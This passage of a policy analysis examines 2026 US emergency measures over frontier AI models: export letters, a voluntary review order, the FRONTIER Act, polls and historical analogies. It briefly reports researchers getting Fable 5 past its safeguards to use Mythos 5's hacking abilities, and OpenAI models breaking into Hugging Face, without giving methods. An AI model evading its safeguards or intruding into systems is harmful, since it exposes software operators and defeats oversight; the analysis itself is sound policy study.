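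Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the revised bill in late July with two cosponsors from each party. LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A separate Obernolte bill would write the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. It cleared the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described little consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

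Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

### When an emergency would be justified

Ordinary law leaves room for emergencies. Rita Floyd, who works on the ethics of security at the University of Birmingham, proposes a test for them in *The Morality of Security* (2019), adapted from just war theory, which concerns when a state may fight. Unlike the Copenhagen School, she has to ask whether the threat is real, because in her view securitization is justified only if there is a real threat to the survival of something that deserves protection. Those who respond must sincerely mean to protect it, expect to do more good than harm, and have a reasonable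 chance of success. They must also end the emergency when the threat has passed.

Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, makes a good test case.

The software that hospitals, banks and power companies use deserves protection, and Mythos's test results pointed to a serious danger. But nobody showed publicly that the reported way around Mythos's safeguards threatened the country's survival, and Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor.

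The officials' sincerity is harder to judge. Lutnick's second letter, which restored access to Mythos 5 for some defenders of critical infrastructure, suggests that they did mean to protect something. But the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court, and Hurel thinks it was making a public example of the company. She notes that after the G7 summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The remark is odd if the danger lay in the models, which had not changed, though he may have been speaking loosely.

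The letter is weakest on proportionality, since it treated friendly countries like hostile ones and cut off every customer's access to both models. Officials can reply that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. But according to Leicht, a demonstration of how Fable's safeguards worked and where they failed finally satisfied them, and Anthropic could have given it without a worldwide shutdown.

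The chance of success was also modest, because GPT-5.5, which had some of the same hacking skills, stayed on sale. The controls ended within three weeks, which counts in their favour. Still, the letter probably fails Floyd's test, mainly on proportion. A shorter suspension tied to a specific flaw would have been easier to defend.

The FRONTIER Act would have changed some of this by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. He would have to put his facts and reasons in writing, state the conditions for lifting the order, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. These requirements would make an unjustified emergency order easier to challenge and end, but they would not guarantee a proportionate one, because he could still restrict "categories of persons" and would not need the agreement of his own under secretary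 for AI.

### Can law keep up?

The main objection to all these proposals is that models improve faster than legislators and standards bodies work. For example, the bill would give Commerce 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire one, so the deadline could fall eighteen months or more after enactment. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in eighteen months.

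King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, answers that the bill stays flexible because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Commerce could also revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This flexibility applies to testing methods but not to whom the law covers. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If cheaper training let a small company build a dangerous model, Congress would have to act again.

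States have moved faster. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that the Illinois legislature went further than California and New York by requiring independent audits. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the strictest failed.

Hurel proposes that governments and labs agree on minimum disclosure before they set formal standards. This would include a shared vocabulary for kinds of access, and published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. The FRONTIER Act has a similar sequence, with a channel for incident reports due within 180 days and the verifiers coming later.

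Phasing doesn't help with a model that is dangerous next month, so some emergency power is probably needed as well. But much of Hurel's first phase could start without Congress or a standards body. For example, the June order's section on frontier models doesn't stop officials from publishing how they choose trusted partners.

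## Did the labs' words bring about the emergency measures?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model was too dangerous to sell to the public. Within ten weeks, President Trump ordered a classified test for such models, and his commerce secretary required a licence before any foreigner could use two of them. Officials had other reasons to act, and the Pentagon had turned against Anthropic weeks before the announcement, so the warning may not have caused these measures, despite the timing.

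Officials and commentators have offered at least six explanations for the emergency measures. Several could apply to the same measure, but each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The labs' danger claims | Measures follow loud warnings, and officials repeat the labs' reasons |
| The models' capabilities | Officials treat equally capable models alike, whatever their makers say |
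| A reported way around a model's safeguards | Officials act soon after the report and relent once the developer responds |
| A contract dispute and political feud | One company suffers while rivals with similar products do not |
| Banks' worries | The Treasury takes the lead, and banks get help early |
| Rivalry with China | Officials restrict foreigners and avoid burdening American labs |

There is little direct evidence of the government's motives. When Anthropic disclosed the export letter in June, the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons for sending it, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out. Outsiders still rely mostly on unnamed officials, one congressional hearing and the court record of the Pentagon dispute.

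### Warnings that led to nothing, and a restriction without one

OpenAI called GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and no emergency measure followed. According to RUSI, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought propagandists could use the technology if it matured, which he expected within a year or two. Seven years later, some of the same people made a similar decision about Mythos, and officials reacted within hours. The biggest difference was what the model could do, but the speakers' standing had also changed. OpenAI was a little-known research lab in 2019, while Anthropic was a Pentagon supplier by 2026.

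The 2023 statement about extinction had much more prominent signatories, but President Biden's order later that year asked developers for reports and did not claim emergency powers over their products. Amodei's remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea did not stop Trump from easing the ban on chip sales. So strong language from a prominent lab was not enough to produce emergency measures.

A lab didn't have to raise the alarm about its own model to face restrictions, either. Sam Altman had dismissed "fear-based marketing" in April, and OpenAI described its cyber models in mild terms, but in June the government still asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic brought restrictions on itself simply by talking. Talk may still have mattered, because officials had been hearing about Mythos for eleven weeks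 and could easily have carried their fear of it over to the next powerful model.

The capabilities explanation fits GPT-5.5 less well. It matched Mythos's April score on the British government's simulated network, yet OpenAI sold it to the public throughout the spring and officials took no action against it. One possible reason is that nobody had presented it as a turning point. Another is that Mythos was far better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Both probably contributed, and no other model makes it possible to separate their effects cleanly.

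### The supply chain designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum five weeks after Amodei's remark at Davos. Ben Thompson connected the two, but nothing in the court record does. In his memorandum, Emil Michael feared that Anthropic might switch off or alter a tool the military relied on. If officials had acted because they thought private companies were building something like a bomb, they should have been wary of OpenAI too. Instead they reached an agreement with it within hours. Wiblin adds that they accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI that they had called intolerable from Anthropic.

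The contract dispute best explains the emergency measures. Claude's capabilities were a background factor, since Hegseth would hardly have threatened to commandeer it if he had thought it ordinary. Neither the banks nor China seems to have played much part.

Anthropic's speech did matter in one respect, because Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's demands. Warnings about AI had little to do with the punishment.

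Securitization theory fits this case better if we treat Hegseth as the speaker. By naming Anthropic a supply chain risk, he changed what the company could legally sell and to whom. Austin's conditions for a successful speech act also apply, since the half of the designation that relied on the procurement statute failed before Lin, while the appeals court let the other half stand.

### The June executive order

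Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed hardest for the order, and he was already worried before Mythos. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* traces his concern partly to the systems that carry payments between banks, and describes Mythos as adding to the pressure. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models. No outside tester had yet published results, so Bessent and Powell were relying on Anthropic's account or on private briefings.

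The alarm then spread inside the government. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash over the response to Mythos, in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. It also reports tension between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, over drafting the order, which the White House had just delayed again.

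The final order seems to have been shaped by someone worried about banks. It puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets this as recognition of Bessent's role, and notes that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise were given only an advisory role. Trump also told agencies to help community banks get security tools, including frontier models, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Leicht thinks small banks' worries first drew Bessent into AI policy.

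So the banks' explanation holds up well, but it is compatible with the explanation from Anthropic's words, because much of what bankers feared in April was what Anthropic had told them. American Banker reports that Anthropic's executives met Powell, Bessent and the bank chiefs at the White House. These events largely fit the Copenhagen School's theory. A speaker with expertise made a claim to an audience that already feared something similar, and someone in that audience had the power to act.

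Even if Anthropic had kept quiet, Britain's testers would probably have found the same hacking skills in any similar model they examined, and bankers would have heard about it. My best guess from this record is that the order would have come later, with much the same content.

Rivalry with China helps explain what Trump left out. Bessent said at the Economic Club of New York that he was trying to balance innovation and safety so that the United States could "maintain our lead". He later told reporters that the order struck "a very good balance", according to FedScoop. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* predicts this pattern and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to win was to out-innovate China and not to "saddle" developers with European-style regulation. But people cite China to argue for almost everything. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley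 sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." So officials' references to China are weak evidence of why they chose one policy over another.

### The export letter

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three days after it launched Fable 5. The administration has given three accounts of why:

- An unnamed official told Axios that another company had reported a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release.
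- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and a loss of trust, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

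These accounts are compatible. Fox Business reports that researchers at Amazon and five other companies got Fable 5 to use the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Those abilities explain why a bypass mattered, the bypass explains the date of the emergency measures, and the bad relations help explain their severity. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, makes such assessments. If it tested these models before release, the new information in those three days was the bypass, whatever the government thought of the models beforehand.

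Anthropic disputes the account of its refusal. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first called without giving details and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes. The administration claimed that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source denied this and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic is a weaker explanation for the controls than it first appears. Lutnick lifted them once the company had agreed to address the risks, while the Pentagon was still fighting it in court. If his department had wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to lift them. Officials may also have wanted to show that the voluntary preview was less voluntary than it looked. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 as the order's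 first test case. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order.

Anthropic's warnings made the bypass more alarming. An official who believed its May warning about releasing such a model without strong safeguards had good reason to panic at a report that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. An unnamed policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the conversation on safety and then seems reluctant to fix a problem should expect a tough response. The warnings contributed, but the letter probably wouldn't have been sent without the bypass.

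### Wiblin's test

In an episode he recorded on 25 March, Wiblin argued that if officials had really concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear arms, they would focus on the whole industry instead of one firm. They would also make rules against incompetent developers and leaks to China, propose legislation, and try to keep AI researchers on their side. He saw none of this and concluded that the Pentagon was not acting out of that fear.

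Anthropic announced Mythos thirteen days later, and events since then give a mixed result.

| What believers would do | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Act on the whole industry | The June order is open to every developer, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request; the export letter covered one company |
| Guard against careless developers and leaks to China | The export letter restricted foreign users, but the preview is voluntary |
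| Propose legislation | Members of Congress wrote the FRONTIER Act; in September the president still opposed regulation |
| Keep researchers on side | Officials met Anthropic daily in June, while the Pentagon kept fighting it in court |

Officials now behave as if they fear hackers. If they thought a company could soon rival the army, they would not leave the most important safeguard voluntary. Their later behaviour also can't show what Hegseth believed in February, so Wiblin's verdict on the designation still holds.

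One weakness of his test is that frightened governments don't always act sensibly. An official might believe the danger is real but lack the legal power to act across an industry, or lose the argument to colleagues who care more about growth. That seems to describe Bessent's situation in the spring fairly well. Failing the test is therefore only moderate evidence of disbelief, and some factions in a government can pass it while others fail.

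### What the public accepted

The administration took all three measures without a vote in Congress, so voters were a secondary audience, though they could still make a measure politically difficult to keep. Three polls covered the Pentagon dispute as it happened. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey conducted for a technology think tank two days before Hegseth announced the designation. The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in early March.

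| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict use, including for surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% for restrictions |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | Companies "should be able to restrict" military use, or the military may use AI tools "any way it wants" | 44% to 25% for restrictions; 32% not sure |
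| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's, after a short description | 47% to 31% for Anthropic |

All three polls show more support for the company than for the Pentagon, but the results depend on the wording. Change Research also asked a general question that offered a compromise, and 42 percent said the company should decide, 23 percent chose the compromise and 17 percent sided with the military.

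Republicans answered differently. In February, 43 percent of them told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to set such limits. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 24 percent agreed and 47 percent preferred to leave the military free. Change Research, which named Hegseth in its question, found Republicans backing him by 62 percent to 14. Hegseth's announcement may have moved them, but the polls asked different questions, and naming a cabinet secretary prompts people to answer as partisans. Morning Consult also found that 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were choosing between two positions that were new to them.

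The partisan fight was over who should set the rules, and people agreed much more about the limits themselves. In Morning Consult's poll, 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. In a March poll of 2,200 people by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, 73 percent wanted a human operator to approve lethal force, and 62 percent opposed letting the government use AI to continuously track citizens' communications and movements (ARI 2026).

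Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The best poll after Mythos is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just after Fable 5 launched and just before Lutnick's letter. Respondents preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. Trump had signed an order for voluntary review eight days before the survey began, so public opinion can't explain why he made it voluntary.

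The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and the national-security version got the least support. Among the three questions that simply asked people to support or oppose a proposal, mandatory safety testing before release got 71 percent support and national-security testing got 59 percent. Republicans supported the security version more than Democrats did, by 65 percent to 56. The proposals differ in substance, so the word "security" may not explain the whole gap. Still, a politician who wanted the widest support for testing would do better to talk about safety.

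None of these polls shows whether people believed what Anthropic said about Mythos, but public trust in AI companies was already low. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic reports that only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

Attitudes to China depend on whether the question forces a choice. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how important it was for America to lead in AI, and 72 percent rated it at least 6 out of 10. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

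### Does threatening language change minds?

Polls can't show what a warning does to people who hear it. Experiments can, because researchers decide at random who hears what.

The experiment closest to this topic is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, which quoted either a security official on staying ahead of China, Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The nationalist and Hawking articles barely changed anyone's views. The Musk article cut agreement with investing more in military AI by 27 percent, but did little to raise support for cooperation with China. Since even the comparison group had read about an arms race, the experiment can't measure the effect of that idea alone.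 It suggests that an appeal to national strength adds little once people have heard about an arms race.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how talk of extinction affects beliefs about AI, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential danger, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. People remained more worried about present harms. These shifts in belief were small, were measured right after reading, and fall far short of consent to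 emergency powers.

Legislators may respond differently from the public. In late 2021 researchers sent randomly chosen emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails containing a story, such as one about competition with China or a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, raised engagement by 30 percent over emails with basic information about the sender. Neutral expert information did equally well. Economic and geopolitical stories did no better than ethical ones, so the study does not support the idea that rivalry is a uniquely powerful frame. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the study measures attention.

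Events may persuade people more than warnings from AI executives do. In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round the firm replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sizable effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled experiment, and it gives no figures. It was also looking for messages that would win support for regulation. Still, the result fits the export letter, where a reported failure moved officials faster than months of warnings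 had. Participants in the first round also backed the proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so support for regulation may not depend on fear.

### Accepting the danger and refusing the remedy

Officials in 2026 often accepted a speaker's claim about a danger and ignored the measure the speaker wanted.

| What the speaker warned of | What the speaker wanted | What the administration did |
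|---|---|---|
| China overtaking America in AI (Amodei, January) | A block on advanced chip sales | Declared a race with China, but eased the ban |
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Amodei, June) | Binding tests, with legal limits on officials' discretion | Set up a voluntary preview for hacking ability alone, with a classified threshold |
| Unsafe releases (Anthropic, 12 June) | A "transparent, fair, clear" legal process for blocking them | Sent a confidential letter to one company |

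In the last case the company agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but objected to how it had stopped this one. Kessler was not persuaded, and when asked at the hearing about making rules in advance, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Other people used the claim to argue for their own remedies. A 3 June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), repeats a press description of Mythos as able to exploit hidden flaws in the software of the world's banks and power grids. It then blames the Treasury for leaving banks exposed by cutting examiners and weakening supervision. Anthropic had asked for neither bank examiners nor export licences. Its warning persuaded people on both sides that something was wrong, and each chose a measure they already favoured or had the power to take.

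## Who gains and who loses authority

In April 2026, American AI companies were deciding which governments to trust. OpenAI began briefing the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) so that it could vet their officials for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By early July, the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports. Officials who had taken the labs' warnings seriously were now making some of the decisions that the labs had made before.

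### A ledger of five powers

The table compares who held five powers over frontier models in spring 2026, before President Trump's June order, with who held them that autumn.

| Power | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Who gained and who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The lab | The lab in law, though OpenAI waited for officials to agree; the Commerce Department has used an export licence to stop a release | The White House and Commerce gained; labs and ordinary users lost |
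| Seeing it first | The lab, then testers and partners it chose | The government, for up to 30 days before partners, if the lab takes part | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies gained; partners wait longer |
| Setting the danger threshold | Each lab, in a framework it published | The NSA director, in secret, for hacking ability; the labs for other dangers | The NSA gained; allies and the public cannot see the threshold, and Congress had no part in setting it |
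| Choosing trusted users | The lab | The lab and officials together | The White House and approved companies gained; labs and allied governments lost |
| Appealing | Customers had no appeal against a lab's refusal | Companies can sue over a formal order, but not to enforce the voluntary framework | Courts kept their powers but have less to review |

The White House denies that it controls releases, with an official saying in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." That is legally correct, but in practice OpenAI did not decide the launch of GPT-5.6 alone. Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released a limited preview two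 days later and launched the model publicly on 9 July, after the administration gave it what Axios calls a green light.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such steps together amount to licensing. That may be slightly too strong, because nobody knows what officials would now do to a lab that released a model without asking. The closest thing to a test came in June, when Anthropic declined to pause Fable 5 and received Lutnick's export letter.

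There is less public evidence about who chooses the trusted users. Two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, and one said that labs would need explicit approval for each partner. The June order only has labs "collaborate" with officials on the choice, but OpenAI did give officials the names of its GPT-5.6 partners, and when Lutnick first eased the controls on Mythos 5, he gave about 100 organisations access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Those organisations could look for flaws in their own software while other customers waited. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other. Nobody has reported anything like that, but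 with an unpublished list, outsiders would have trouble finding out.

Officials presented the voluntary framework to companies on 4 August and do not plan to publish it. A White House official had said that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The June order's threshold covers only hacking, so the vaguer wording may let officials review models for other reasons.

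The NSA gains most from the threshold. Leicht expects its influence to come more from delay than from formal vetoes, since officials who see a model first can test it slowly or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. The 30-day limit offers a lab little protection because, under section 5(c), the June order creates no right that a court could enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include such a clause, but it means a lab could not sue under the order if the review took 40 days.

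The agencies don't always act together, either. The NSA was using the latest version of Mythos when Lutnick sent his letter, and Nextgov reports that the controls affected the agency too. Axios's sources say officials from several agencies will take part in reviews, so the NSA will probably have to share its influence.

Congress has lost influence mainly by not acting. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A voluntary arrangement gives officials much of the same control and gives judges little to strike down. Judges did review the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, because it was a formal act. Lutnick withdrew the export controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, before any court ruled on whether he had the power to impose them.

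Ordinary users have no part in these decisions. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Users may have gained some safety if the delays gave defenders time to fix software, but nobody has measured that.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

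In her June essay for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel predicted that treating access as a security matter would cause fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

Fragmentation means that each lab and government sets its own terms of access, with no common criteria. The events of that summer support Hurel. Anthropic and OpenAI ran separate programs, Lutnick exempted some organisations from the controls on one model but not the other, and officials discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI alone. But labs had been setting their own terms since GPT-2, as she acknowledges, so officials mostly added their own terms to a system that was already fragmented. The August framework may have reduced fragmentation for the largest companies, which now work from one document. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those that know its contents.

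The framework creates a different division, between closed and open models. It exempts open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. Hurel had warned that officials were focusing on closed models while open ones caught up. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which finished a simulated network attack that only closed models had completed before. A criminal can download Kimi K3 immediately, while a hospital that wants an American lab's best closed model may have to wait for officials to review it.

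Hurel uses "exclusion" to mean shutting out every country except the United States. In June, this applied to Anthropic's two strongest models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The exclusion has since eased, though allies have no assurance that they will keep the access they have. Foreign customers regained Fable 5 in July, and Britain's AI Security Institute published research on Mythos 5 in October. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking that month whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

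Hurel uses *capture* to mean regulatory capture in reverse, where a government shapes what a lab sells because each lab bargains alone. Both leading labs fit her description. Altman told employees that the limited GPT-5.6 launch was "not our preferred long term model" but went ahead with it, and Anthropic regained its customers after making promises that covered "future models". However, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, so the capture is partial.

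Ordinary regulatory capture may also be happening. Hurel notes that a lab with a close relationship to the government can win contracts and keep rivals out. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers escape the 30-day review, but they cannot plan for rules they have never seen.

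Companies that bargained together did better. In July, officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The Little Tech Association wrote to them on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others published a joint statement defending open models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed labs did not sign it at first, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other side in Washington that week. The framework that officials presented in August did not restrict released open models. Officials may have made that choice because they saw no practical way to recall published files, not because of the campaign, but the outcome still supports Hurel's view that labs would resist pressure better with a common standard.

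### What other countries can do

In an August paper, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country without a frontier lab could keep up by making its own models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

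Countries are building anyway, with results that leave them partly dependent.

| Place | What it is building | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The Falcon open models; a 5-gigawatt campus under an agreement with Washington | American chips and export conditions, including limits on cooperation with China |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each | Imported chips, and electricity at roughly twice the American price |
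| India | Sarvam, a family of models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
| Britain | An open national model, due in late 2026, and a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030 | Access to American frontier models |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper goal that they call inference sovereignty, which means running a model on machines the country controls, even if somebody else trained it. They estimate it would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An open model stored in the country is the obvious choice.

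That option has weaknesses. People can strip out an open model's safeguards, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next generation. Washington could also restrict which foreign models American and allied firms may use. Running the models also takes specialised hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights, buy the hardware to run them, and regularly rehearse switching over.

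Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion over AI to drive customers away in the same way. Leicht told Axios in June that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

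Both may be right over different periods. Navigation satellites work for many years after launch, but a national AI model can fall behind within months, so a rival to the American labs is harder to sustain than a rival to GPS. Customers who will accept a slightly worse model can switch away from the American labs much sooner, because they don't have to build one. Hurel reports that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Washington may keep control of the strongest models for years while losing influence over the ones that much of the world uses every day.

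### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government has tried to control powerful software before. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and required exporters to get a licence. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and security agencies feared that foreign enemies would use it to communicate in secret.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. Software companies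 complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products. The agencies that had called encryption a threat had legal authority at first, but they could not stop the copies from spreading, and by 2000 the government had removed most of the export controls.

Closed AI models are easier to control than open ones. Anthropic's customers never hold a copy of Mythos, so Lutnick could cut off users around the world by writing to only one company. Large clusters of AI chips are also hard to hide, because one with 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Leicht adds that labs need the government's goodwill, and that officials could use advanced AI to monitor anyone trying to catch up.

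Open models are much more like PGP, since anyone with the hardware can run a published copy. Control over any particular ability also weakens over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. The US government can probably control the newest closed American models, but not abilities that were new last year or models trained in China.

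Software firms spent the 1990s fighting export controls, but today's leading labs mostly comply. Leicht thinks they do so partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products increasingly alarm them. If he is right, labs that believe their own warnings are less likely to resist when officials act on those warnings.

### The World Health Organization's emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency with many experts but no police force, gained authority by naming threats. Before 2005, its international regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it depended heavily on governments to report their own outbreaks.

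In 2003 SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from southern China. WHO officials publicly criticized the Chinese government's handling of it and advised people to put off unnecessary travel to places including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. No rule clearly allowed them to do this. Canadian officials protested, but governments generally went along. In 2005 WHO's member states revised the International Health Regulations so that the director-general could declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the country concerned objected.

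The political scientists Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argued in 2014 that the WHO's response to a crisis was securitization by an international organisation. WHO officials had claimed exceptional authority, and governments then made it permanent. The two called the danger an "emergency trap", in which emergency powers and the habit of seeing threats reinforce each other.

When the WHO raised its alert for the 2009 swine flu pandemic to the highest level, it triggered vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance, but the virus proved milder than many had feared. The WHO kept the names of its emergency committee secret during the pandemic to shield the members from pressure, and critics pointed out that some WHO advisers had worked with drug companies. An outside review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but the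 secrecy had made the suspicion hard to answer at the time. The White House now faces the same problem with its unpublished framework.

The WHO can declare a health emergency and advise governments on how to respond, but it cannot command them. In early 2020 it advised against travel restrictions over COVID-19, and many countries closed their borders anyway.

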